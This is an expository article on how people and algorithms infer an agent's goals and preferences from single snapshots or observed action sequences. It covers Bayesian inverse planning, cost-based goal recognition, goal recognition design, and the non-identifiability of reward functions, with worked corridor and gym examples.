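# Inferring Goals from a Single Snapshot and from Observed Actions

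## The question, the kinds of evidence and the basic terms

Goal inference means using evidence about someone's behaviour to work out what they are trying to bring about. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists write programs that do it. The evidence comes in two main forms. An *action sequence*, which technical papers call a trajectory, is an ordered record of states of the world and the actions that link them. A *snapshot* is one observed state, with no record of what came before or after.

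For example, a photograph shows a woman standing halfway between a desk and a door, facing the desk, with a coat over her arm. An observer familiar with offices will probably conclude that she has just arrived for work. A ten-second film ending on the same frame shows her get up from the desk, pick up the coat, walk to the door, put a hand on the handle, stop, pat her pockets and turn back. After watching the film, the observer concludes that she was leaving and has forgotten something. The photograph was enough to guess that she is heading for the desk, but it suggested the wrong reason. Even the film doesn't show what she forgot or how much she would mind going without it.

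### Why value learning meets both kinds of evidence

*Value learning* means getting a machine to work out what people want from evidence about them, instead of telling it in full. Nate Soares argued in *The value learning problem* (2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this is worth attempting because a machine acts as its makers programmed it, and the program may not match their intentions well.

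Most of the evidence researchers have used to infer goals consists of actions, such as demonstrating a task or choosing between two options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys these sources and adds some that people supply without meaning to, such as pushing a robot away or switching it off. The current state of a home is also evidence. A robot that finds shoes lined up at the entrance can infer that someone put effort into arranging them, because shoes don't end up in a row on their own. On its first day, a household robot can see the whole house but has no record of what happened there before. From then on, it can also observe what people do.

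Jeon and colleagues treat every such piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options. Shoes in a row are informative because they could have been left in a heap. Often the observer has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong conclusion about what the person wanted. This risk applies to films as much as to photographs.

### Four kinds of snapshot

The office photograph shows an agent (whoever or whatever is acting) partway through an activity. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that the usual methods for inferring a goal from actions fail here, because there are "simply no actions to condition on". The observer must guess where the agent came from as well as where it is going. The agent's position can still help. In one of their puzzles, a figure on a grid stands next to a green key, and locked doors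 block the way to some coloured gems. The natural reading is that the figure is going for the key because it wants the blue gem.

A finished outcome is the state the agent was trying to bring about, such as a made bed or a word spelled in toy blocks. It identifies the goal almost directly if the observer knows that the agent had finished. Blocks that read CAR may be a complete word, or the first three letters of CART if the agent was interrupted. Engineers sometimes instruct a robot by specifying a finished outcome. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, distinguish this kind of deliberately chosen goal state from the state in which a robot happens to start work, which nobody chose in order to communicate a goal.

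A *trace* shows only the effects of an absent agent's actions, such as crumbs on a counter or drawers left open. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) divides the observer's task into detecting that an agent was there, determining what happened and explaining why. Detection is unnecessary when the agent is in the picture, but it can fail with a trace because gravity and other natural forces also produce order. The paper's opening example is a vulture's wing bone from a German cave, about 40,000 years old, with evenly rounded holes along it. A replica produced recognisable notes, which suggests that the bone was a flute.

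Many traces are by-products. Nobody eats a biscuit to make crumbs, so an observer who took the crumbs for the intended outcome would infer an absurd goal. Much behaviour also leaves no trace. In an interview for Smithsonian's *How to Be a Snoop*, the psychologist Sam Gosling gives smiling and saying hello as examples, and contrasts them with tidying a book collection, which does leave one.

An environment shaped over a long time differs again, because it reflects many actions, often by several people with different purposes. Shah and colleagues, who built an algorithm that infers a reward function from a single state of such an environment, use the example of a fragile vase in the middle of a room. If people have been crossing the room for some time and the vase is still whole, they have probably been carefully walking around it. The evidence here is the absence of damage. The observer also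 needs to know how the environment behaves when people leave it alone, in order to tell which features people are responsible for.

One scene can contain several of these kinds of evidence. In a kitchen early in the morning, the clean pans are the finished outcome of last night's washing-up, the coffee ring on the counter is a trace, and the arrangement of the cupboards developed over years.

### Kinds of action sequence

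An observer may have one action sequence or many. One film of the woman in the office is evidence about a single afternoon, while films of thirty afternoons may show that she usually leaves at five. Extra films taken under the same conditions mainly help the observer tell a slip from an intention. If conditions vary, with rain on one day and an unfinished report on another, the films also show what she will put up with to leave on time.

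A *goal* is the outcome that an agent is acting to bring about on one occasion, while a *preference* is a lasting ranking of outcomes, including how much one is worth against another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) makes a similar distinction between goals, which people form afresh for each situation, and general preferences, which apply across situations. Anyone who infers a preference from a single sequence of actions therefore assumes that the occasion was typical.

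Sequences also differ in whether they include the final outcome. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) gives an example with lettered blocks, in which the agent is building one of three stacks: RED, BED or SAD. The agent clears the D and the E, puts the E on the D, picks up the R and puts it on the E. That last action makes it plain that the goal is RED. If the record stops just before it, the R in the agent's hand favours RED but does not prove it, because the stack so far would serve BED equally well.

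Some action sequences don't include the intended outcome because the agent failed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, observe that people can infer goals even then, and can step in to help when they see a plan going wrong. If a man trips while carrying a tray of tea, a photograph of the broken cups shows a result he did not want, but a film of the seconds before makes his purpose obvious.

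### Three targets of rising difficulty

The easiest thing to infer is which of a few goals an agent is pursuing. The observer has a short list, such as the three words above, and only needs to rank the options. Deciding whether the woman is leaving or fetching something is far easier than thinking of every reason to cross an office.

The strength of the agent's preference is harder to infer. By turning back, the woman shows that the forgotten object is worth at least a few seconds' walk to her. If a taxi is waiting outside with its meter running, she shows that the object is worth the extra fare as well. Its value to her is at least as great as what she is willing to give up for it, and no greater than what she refuses to give up. A photograph seldom shows what she would give up by turning back or by going on.

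The observer must also get the agent's beliefs right. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and wrongly believe the can contains it.

The most demanding target is a full *reward function*, a rule that gives every state of the world, including those the agent has never encountered, a number for how good it is to the agent. In De Font-Reaulx's example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, but most have never had occasion to show it. An inferred reward function can also assign value to the wrong thing. If a program observes a woman getting a flu vaccination and infers that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, it has no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx thinks a better representation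 can close such gaps, because people value many things as means to others. An observer who knows that someone cares about health can infer that person's attitude to scorpions.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that the target is well defined. They argue that people may have no fixed rate at which they would trade some things they value for others, and that they construct preferences from their reasons and values as they go. If so, no amount of data would yield a complete function, because the person does not have one.

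### The formal terms

Researchers usually describe the situation as a *Markov decision process*, a model of behavior made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The probabilities reflect uncertainty about where the ball will land, and the reward is minus one point for each shot. A goal can be represented as a very simple reward function, with a reward for reaching one particular state and a small penalty for every step before it.

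The word "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The state does not necessarily reveal how it came about. A golf ball in a bunker may have got there in one bad shot or three, and unless the state includes the score, a photograph of the ball does not show which.

To get from behaviour to goals, an observer needs an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. The most common one is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann or softmax rationality: better actions are more likely, but mistakes happen. For an agent in state s with goal g, the probability of action a is

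P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from taking it and then continuing sensibly towards g. The sum runs over all actions a′ available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how consistently the agent chooses higher-value actions. Suppose someone wants to leave, and a step towards the door is worth one unit more than a step towards the desk. With β at 0, the two steps are equally likely. With β at 1, the odds favour the door by about 2.7 to 1, and with β at 3, by about 20 to 1. As β grows without limit, the probability that the agent takes the best action approaches one.

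The formula makes serious mistakes rare and minor ones common, which is often reasonable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that it remains the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's choices between answers. But in the 2024 paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that human errors are systematic. For instance, people react to how a choice is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Random noise does not reproduce such patterns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the formula describes an inability to find the best action, and does not by itself describe someone who is still learning.

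*Bayes' rule* then turns the assumption around:

P(goal | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the evidence. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the agent had that goal. Their product, rescaled so that all the candidates add up to one, is the observer's new degree of belief. If two goals seemed equally plausible and the evidence is nine times as probable under one of them, the odds become nine to one in favor of that goal. The rule is the same for both kinds of evidence, but the likelihood of a film comes from the probabilities of the actions in it, while for a photograph the observer has to consider all the paths that could have passed through the state it shows.

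*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goal from its actions by working out which goal would have led a roughly rational agent to act that way. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. The inferred goal depends on which goals the observer considers. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. An observer who assumes that goals never change and have no intermediate steps can only conclude that she is moving erratically.

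*Inverse reinforcement learning* is inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour and noted that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Their two intended uses, quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), were modelling how humans and animals learn and giving an artificial agent a reward function that makes it perform well. Baker and colleagues use the name almost interchangeably with inverse planning. The distinction is still useful, because picking one goal from a list requires much less evidence than recovering a whole reward function.

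### Two meanings of "reliable"

Researchers can call an inference reliable because observers agree with each other, because observers agree with a mathematical model, or because the inference is correct about the agent. Checking correctness requires comparing the inference with what the agent wanted. In *A room with a cue*, Gosling and colleagues (2002) examine judgements of people's personalities from their offices and bedrooms, and treat consensus among observers and accuracy about the occupant as separate questions.

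The office photograph shows why the difference matters. Ten observers might all say that the woman has just arrived, and they would all be wrong. A good model of human judgement would predict their answer, because a model that closely matches people also reproduces their mistakes.

Testing whether an inference is correct requires an independent record of what the agent wanted. An experimenter can assign a goal beforehand, or wait and see whether the woman picks up her keys. To measure the strength of a preference, the experimenter has to ask her or observe other choices, and both methods introduce errors. An experimenter can check a full reward function directly only in an artificial world whose designer wrote the function down.

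## Calculating what one state and what a path reveal about a goal

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs the likelihood of the evidence under each candidate goal. For an action sequence, the observer gets it by multiplying. If the agent starts in state s₁ and takes actions a₁ to aₙ, passing through states s₂ to sₙ on the way, then

P(actions | s₁, g) = P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

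Each factor comes from an assumption about how people choose, such as noisy rationality. The observer can update the calculation before the path is complete, multiplying by one more factor after each action.

A snapshot has no actions to multiply, so the observer averages over all the starts and paths the agent might have taken:

P(x | g) = Σ P(s) × P(path | s, g) × w(x, path)

Here x is the state in the snapshot, and the sum runs over every start s and every path from s to the goal. P(s) is the probability of starting at s. P(path | s, g) is the product in the first formula, so the calculation for a snapshot repeats the calculation for an observed path once for every path in the sum. The last term, w, is one divided by the number of states on the path if the path goes through x, and zero otherwise.

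This weight expresses the *size principle*, which Chandra and colleagues take from earlier work by Joshua Tenenbaum. A photographer who is equally likely to press the shutter at any point on a walk has a one in five chance of catching the walker in a particular cell if the walk covers five cells, and a one in fifty chance if it covers fifty. So a snapshot favours short paths through the observed state. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger use the same weight for a trace, assuming that someone eating a biscuit is equally likely to drop crumbs anywhere along the way.

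### A corridor with two boxes

In this example, a corridor has seven cells in a row, with box A in cell 1, box B in cell 7, and doors at cells 3 and 6. Someone enters through one of the doors, walks to one of the boxes by the shortest route and stops there. Both doors are equally likely, and so are both boxes, whichever door the walker used. The observer has a plan of the corridor with a dot marking the walker in cell 4, but cannot tell which way the walker is facing.

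Suppose the walker is going to A. The route from door 3 covers cells 3, 2 and 1 and misses cell 4. The route from door 6 covers six cells, counting the door and the box, and one of them is cell 4. The chance of finding the walker in cell 4 is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/6, or 1/12.

If the walker is going to B, the route from door 3 covers five cells, including cell 4, and the route from door 6 covers only cells 6 and 7. The chance that the photograph shows the walker in cell 4 is therefore ½ × 1/5 + ½ × 0, or 1/10. With both boxes equally likely beforehand, the probability of B is 1/10 divided by the sum of 1/10 and 1/12, which is 6/11, or about 55%. This is barely above the 50% the observer started with, and B is slightly more likely only because the route to B through cell 4 is one cell shorter.

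Other cells are more informative:

| Walker's cell | Chance if going to A | Chance if going to B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (each) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/10 | 2/7 (29%) |
| 4 or 5 (each) | 1/12 | 1/10 | 6/11 (55%) |
| 6 | 1/12 | 7/20 | 21/26 (81%) |
| 7 | 0 | 7/20 | 1 |

An observer who always guesses the more likely box will be right 82.5% of the time, averaged over all possible photographs.

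Knowing which door the walker used is enough to identify the goal. If the walker in cell 4 came in by door 3, the goal must be B, because the shortest route from cell 3 to cell 1 does not pass through cell 4. If the walker came in by door 6, the goal must be A. Seeing a single step also identifies the goal, since a walker who moves from cell 4 to cell 5 is on the way to B.

The figure of 6/11 depends on how the photograph was taken. The size principle applies when someone picks a walk and then picks a moment in it. A security camera that takes a picture once a minute catches long walks more often than short ones, which exactly cancels the principle's penalty for length. With such a camera, a walker in cell 4 is equally likely to be going to either box.

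### When the walker makes mistakes

So far, the walker in the corridor has been perfectly efficient. Suppose instead that one step in ten goes the wrong way. A step towards B then has a probability of 9/10 if the walker wants B and 1/10 if the walker wants A, so each step towards B multiplies the odds on B by 9. Starting from even odds, one step gives 9 to 1, two give 81 to 1 and three give 729 to 1. A step towards A divides the odds by 9, so after three steps towards B and one back, they are 81 to 1.

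In the formula for noisy rationality, this error rate corresponds to a β of about 1.1. A wrong step leaves the walker two steps further from the goal than a correct one would, so a correct step is about 9 times as likely, since exp(1.1 × 2) ≈ 9.

The odds grow this fast only if each mistake is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one walker in ten has misread the sign and thinks the boxes are the other way round. Such a walker goes wrong at every step, so the first step towards B still gives odds of 9 to 1, but later steps leave them unchanged. An observer who multiplies by 9 at each step will become far too confident.

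### How much more the walker wants one box

To measure strength of preference, we assume that the walker chooses the box after coming in and loses one unit of value with each step. The walker picks the box whose value, minus the number of steps to reach it, is higher.

From door 3, box B is four steps away and box A is two. A walker who chooses B shows that

value of B − 4 ≥ value of A − 2

so B is worth at least two steps more than A. From door 6, B is one step away and A is five. Choosing B from there shows that

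value of B − 1 ≥ value of A − 5

which means only that A is worth at most four steps more than B. The walker may like B better, may not care, or may rather like A but not enough to walk to it. Both films end with someone opening box B, but only the film from door 3 shows that the walker prefers it.

Under these assumptions, the photograph of cell 4 is more useful than before. A walker going to B from there must have come from door 3 and passed up A, the nearer box. A walker going to A must have come from door 6 and passed up B, which requires a preference for A worth at least four steps. Either way, the walker is heading for the more distant box, so the observer can rule out indifference without knowing which box the walker prefers.

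People don't weigh costs this precisely, so researchers usually replace the inequalities with choice probabilities. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) models an agent that picks a goal by applying the softmax rule to each goal's reward minus the cost of the shortest path to it. With β at 1, a walker who values both boxes equally still chooses B from door 3 about 12% of the time. Seeing the walker choose B once from that door therefore makes a strong preference for B more likely but doesn't prove it.

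An experimenter who controls the doors can choose the more revealing one. If the difference in value could be anything from ten steps in favour of A to ten in favour of B, the walker will choose B from door 3 with probability 0.4 and from door 6 with probability 0.7. An observer learns more when the two choices are closer to equally likely, so door 3 is better than door 6, and a door in the middle, at cell 4, would be better still. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) automates this kind of decision by training a model to predict how much an observer would learn about an agent from watching it in each candidate environment.

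### Why a frame cannot beat its own film

If a photograph is a frame from a film, it cannot on average reveal more about the goal than the film does. The proof takes only a few lines. Information theorists measure what evidence reveals about a goal by how much it reduces the observer's uncertainty on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle an even choice between two options. Writing I for this quantity,

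I(goal; film and frame) = I(goal; film) + I(goal; frame, once the film is known)

The last term is zero. Anyone who has the film can pick a frame from it at random, and doing so teaches them nothing new about the walker. The observer could also look at the frame first:

I(goal; film and frame) = I(goal; frame) + I(goal; film, once the frame is known)

The last term here cannot be negative, and the left-hand sides are the same, so I(goal; film) is at least as large as I(goal; frame). This is a case of the *data processing inequality*. In the corridor with the efficient walker, a film of the whole walk provides one bit, and a frame picked at random from it provides about half a bit.

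The theorem is about averages, so a single film can mislead. Suppose an error-prone walker who wants B is standing in cell 6 and steps back to cell 5 by mistake. A film of that step points to A, although its first frame alone points to B. An observer who reasons correctly gains more from other films than they lose on misleading ones like this. The theorem assumes such an observer, and someone with a poor model of how people walk might do better with the photograph.

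It also doesn't apply when the photograph isn't a frame from the film. Suppose two paths lead across a lawn from the gate to the house, and the owner takes the left one either 60% or 40% of the time. A film of the owner taking the left path once multiplies the odds on "60%" by only 1.5. A photograph of the lawn after a hundred crossings may show from the wear that about sixty were by the left path and forty by the right, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000.

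The worn lawn is a single state, but a hundred crossings produced it. The theorem implies only that a photograph of the lawn cannot reveal more than a film of all hundred crossings would. An environment that people have shaped for years can therefore be better evidence than ten seconds of video, especially of lasting preferences. The ten seconds of video will probably be more useful for inferring where the owner is going this afternoon. The photograph also loses some of what the full film would show, such as the order of the crossings and whether the owner or the postman made them.

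### Goal recognition in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that find a series of actions leading to a goal. Researchers in this field call the reverse problem, inferring the goal from the actions, *goal recognition*. For a long time, they usually wrote a library of plans in advance and looked for the one that best matched the observed actions. That is hard to do for a city, where the number of routes between two addresses is practically unlimited.

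Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner that works out plans as needed. Their first paper, *Plan recognition as planning* (2009), accepted a goal only if the observed actions fitted a perfectly efficient plan for it, which ruled out anyone who took a slight detour. In *Probabilistic plan recognition using off-the-shelf classical planners* (2010), they compared two costs for each goal instead: the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. Calling the first cost minus the second Δ, the probability of the goal is proportional to

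exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The lower Δ is, the more probable the goal. A woman walking past the bakery may well be going to the station if the bakery is on a shortest route there, but she probably isn't if passing it adds a mile to the trip.

The method requires solving two planning problems for each goal, and the plan that avoids the observations is the harder one to find. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, Masters and Sardina (2019) proved that for route-finding one can nearly always subtract the cost of an optimal plan instead and get the same answer. In the corridor, the original version fails because no route from door 3 to box B avoids cell 4. With the simpler version, Δ is 0 for B and 2 for A, because going to cell 4 and back adds two steps to the journey to A. With β at 1, the probability of B is about 81%.

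The two versions give different rankings when the only efficient route passes several possible destinations. Masters and Sardina give the example of a passenger who boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road and is still on it at Great Portland Street, with King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street further along. The simpler version ranks the three equally. The original puts King's Cross first, because going there the other way round the circle would have been the longest detour. Masters and Sardina doubt that this is a sound reason to prefer it.

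Ramírez and Geffner also consider only the most efficient plan of each type and ignore how many such plans there are, an approximation that the snapshot formula avoids. In one of Masters and Sardina's grids, one destination has two efficient routes and another has 3,003. Someone on one of the two routes ought to be much more likely to be going to the first destination, since a person heading for the other had thousands of alternatives, but Ramírez and Geffner's method treats the destinations as equally likely.

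### How little of the path is needed

Masters and Sardina's most surprising result is that, once the observer knows where a journey began, the current location ranks the possible destinations in the same order as the whole path does. Imagine a traveller who enters an airport, buys a newspaper, looks for a toilet, gets a coffee and is now standing near gate 12. All that wandering cost the same number of steps whichever gate the traveller is going to. It adds the same amount to the Δ of every gate and so drops out of the comparison. What remains for each gate is

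cost from here to the gate − cost from the entrance to the gate

The gate with the lowest figure ranks first. For the walker in cell 4 who entered through door 3, the figure is 3 − 4 = −1 for box B and 3 − 2 = 1 for box A. The difference is 2, as before.

The same holds exactly for the error-prone walker. Each step towards B multiplies the odds by 9 and each step back divides them by 9, so the change in the odds depends only on the net number of steps towards B. The observer can find that number from the first and last frames alone.

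Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on 774 problems, using maps from the game StarCraft and maps of connected rooms. The formula that uses only the current location always gave the same top destination as the versions that use the observed path. It took about three seconds per problem on the room maps, while the original cost comparison took about a minute at best and often ran past the three-minute limit.

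The probabilities usually differed, because only the ranking is guaranteed. In the corridor, with β at 1, the location formula gives B a probability of 73%, while the simpler cost comparison gives 81%. The ranking is guaranteed only if the location contains everything relevant about the agent's situation and the agent cannot reorder parts of the journey or do them simultaneously. Route-finding on a map meets these conditions, but cooking a meal does not.

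The formula also treats a traveller who walks straight to gate 12 the same as one who zigzags past every other gate first. Many people would be less sure of the second traveller's goal. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019), the same two researchers, Masters and Sardina, measure how inefficient the path has been so far and lower the method's confidence accordingly. The observer again needs to know the path to do this.

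Much of a film's advantage over a photograph can therefore lie in its first frame. Someone who photographs a person in a building and also knows which entrance they used may rank the possible destinations as well as someone who followed them all the way.

### How long an agent can act without revealing its goal

An observed path may also be useless because nothing in it distinguishes one goal from another. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure this problem with *worst case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take while still being on an efficient path to at least two different goals.

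The example is an airport hall with one entrance and two exits, one on each side, for domestic and international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the measure is 4. A film of those four steps shows only that the passenger is going to one of the exits, while a photograph taken just after the turn shows which one. In the corridor the measure is 0, because the first step from either door already points to one of the boxes.

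Designers can change the building to make people's goals clearer. In the airport example, a single well-placed barrier reduces the measure from 4 to 0 without making anyone's shortest route longer. Keren and colleagues looked for such changes in 710 problems from four standard sets, without lengthening the shortest way to reach any goal. Their better search method found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one set of grids, 21% in another, 14% in a delivery task and 9% in a task about stacking lettered blocks. In most problems, either no such improvement existed or the search ran out of time.

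The measure assumes that the agent is perfectly efficient and that the observer sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* drops the second assumption. It counts the steps an agent can take before the visible part of the path reveals the goal, and searches for the best places to put sensors.

Agents can also make their goals easier to read. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a baby on a grid with a sweet and a cupcake. If the baby moves south, it probably wants the sweet, but it might want the cupcake. An actor playing the baby could make it obvious that the goal is the cupcake by going west, though that route is less efficient. The researchers wrote a program that chooses characters' movements for their effect on a simulated audience. In one study, viewers of its animations were nine times as likely to recognise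 the relationship between two characters as viewers of animations in which the characters pursued their goals efficiently. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison to produce plans that an observer can read.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The methods described so far treat a mistake as a wrong step or wasted effort. People also make mistakes because they don't think far enough ahead. Someone may use their only key on the nearest door and then find that a second door behind it needs another key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search to recognise goals from behaviour like this.

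The algorithm assumes that the agent looks ahead for a limited time, acts on the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. How far it looks ahead varies at random. In the main experiments, the agent considered 38 possible states on average before it stopped to act. The observer's program keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, with ten guesses for each possible goal in these experiments. After every new observation, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, which saves a lot of computation.

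The assumption about why agents make mistakes matters when an agent turns back. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random steps will see walking back to fetch a key as a series of slips, and will change its beliefs slowly. If the observer instead assumes that mistakes come from short-sighted planning, it can take turning back as a sign of a new plan and change its beliefs at once. People seem to change their beliefs quickly too. In a small pilot study with ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumed random missteps.

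Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy on four tasks, after a quarter, half and three quarters of each path. The table gives the share of cases in which the algorithm ranked the true goal first and, in brackets, the average probability it gave that goal.

| Task | Number of goals | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 53% (0.44) | 56% (0.50) | 67% (0.62) |
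| Collecting a gem behind locked doors | 3 | 74% (0.37) | 74% (0.51) | 74% (0.61) |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 78% (0.47) | 84% (0.83) | 91% (0.90) |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65% (0.56) | 87% (0.87) | 87% (0.87) |

Accuracy generally rises as the algorithm sees more of the path, but by very different amounts across tasks. In the blocks task, half the path is enough for the algorithm to reach fairly high confidence. In the gem task, the share of correct first guesses stays at 74% while the probability assigned to the true goal goes up, so the extra observations increase confidence without correcting many wrong guesses. For the server attacks, accuracy stops improving after the halfway point.

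These figures slightly overstate the algorithm's accuracy, because a program produced the paths and, for the inefficient ones, used the same model of planning that the algorithm assumes. When five people supplied the paths instead, the algorithm ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path in 79% of cases for the gems and 73% for the blocks. It was noticeably less accurate on the people's block-stacking than on the program's.

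An adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison was often more accurate than Sequential Inverse Plan Search. After three quarters of an inefficient path, it ranked the true goal first in every case for three of the tasks and in 83% of cases for the gems task. Sequential Inverse Plan Search did so in between 67% and 97% of cases, but it was faster. The cost comparison needed up to thirty times as much computing per step.

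The cost comparison does worse when a plan fails permanently. In one example, an agent wants the blue gem, ignores two keys it will need later, and uses its only key on the first door in the way. Sequential Inverse Plan Search does not clearly favor any gem when the agent picks up that key. It rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the red gem's door, and it identifies blue as the goal around the time the agent turns to the door in front of the blue gem. It still infers blue after the agent gets stuck.

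The cost comparison assumes that the agent can still reach every goal. When that assumption fails in one example, the method goes back to treating all three gems as equally likely, including the red one it had already ruled out. In another example, it picks the yellow gem simply because the agent can no longer reach the others. The method that assumes random missteps favours the red gem in both examples.

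These worked examples show that the algorithm can recover a goal from a failed attempt, but not how often it does, because the researchers did not measure accuracy over a large set of failed plans. Most of their tasks do not allow a plan to fail irreversibly.

### Later methods

Sequential Inverse Plan Search chooses from a short, hand-written list of goals, and it requires a description of the task and fixed assumptions about what the agent knows and values. Later work has relaxed each of these requirements. The 2025 paper on language-informed synthesis uses a successor algorithm, Sequential Inverse Agent Modeling, which can infer goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together. Inferring them together matters in the corridor because someone who walks to box B from door 3 may value B highly or may not know that box A is there.

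*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list of goals with short computer programs, which can express steps, their order and constraints on how to carry them out. A robot that watches someone lay a table could then infer "forks on the left, plates first" even if nobody had listed that goal in advance. *AutoToM* (2025) automates an earlier stage, choosing a model of the agent for each question. It decides, for example, whether beliefs matter as well as goals, and adjusts the model as it goes.

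Other researchers do without a description of the task. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) lists several methods that learn to recognise goals from experience, using neural networks or learned estimates of how good each action is. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) keeps the planning model but generalises the cost comparison by measuring how far the observations depart from the whole range of estimated paths to a goal. Ramírez and Geffner used only the lowest-cost path. In Masters and Sardina's grid, a method of this kind could take account of the difference between having two routes and having 3,003.

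## What a complete record of behaviour leaves undetermined

Most of the methods above choose from a list of possible goals. An observer who wants to infer a whole reward function could film everything a person ever does and still not know which of many reward functions the person has. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of that evidence would single it out.

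In Ng and Russell's original version of the problem, the agent always takes a best available action. A reward function that is zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, because every action is equally good. Many others fit too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observer can assign any positive reward to the action the agent takes in each state and zero to the rest. Ng and Russell chose the function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to prefer that function.

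An agent who makes mistakes reveals more. Under noisy rationality, a reward function of zero predicts that the agent picks actions at random, so a steady preference for one action refutes it. The frequencies also show how much better one action is than another:

ln(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

The frequencies show only these differences. Behaviour does not show how much of each Q is the reward for the action itself and how much is what the agent expects to gain later.

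### Potential shaping

Suppose a man leaving his office either goes straight home or goes to the gym first. A reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much to him, which means that his *discount factor*, γ, is 0.9. He might go to the gym for the way he feels afterwards, or because he enjoys the gym itself:

| Step | Reward if he goes for the feeling afterwards | Reward if he goes for the gym itself |
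|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 5 | 5 |
| Office to gym | 0 | 9 |
| Gym to home | 8 | −2 |
| Total for going home by way of the gym | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 9 + 0.9 × (−2) = 7.2 |

In both cases the gym is worth 2.2 more to him than going straight home. With β at 1, he goes to the gym about nine evenings in ten. Films of ten thousand evenings would give a very precise estimate of this difference, but they would not show which column is right.

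The change from one column to the other is an example of *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state the action leads to, and Φ, the potential, assigns each state an arbitrary number, except that states where the activity ends get zero. In the example, Φ is 10 for the gym and 0 elsewhere. The man gains 9 when he enters the gym and loses 10 when he leaves, and the two cancel exactly when discounted back to the office.

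Cao and colleagues proved how much freedom this leaves in the reward function, using a model closely related to noisy rationality. For any long-run values the observer assigns to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour. With 100 states and four actions in each, a reward function has 400 numbers. Behaviour provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards in situations the agent never encounters are also undetermined.

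The logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities is one reward function that always fits, as Pranjal Rawat and John Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the man in the office, it assigns −0.1 to going to the gym, −2.3 to going straight home and 0 to going home from the gym. These rewards describe someone who never thinks ahead and just likes doing what he usually does. Cao and colleagues observe that many popular algorithms tacitly assume that people are short-sighted in this way.

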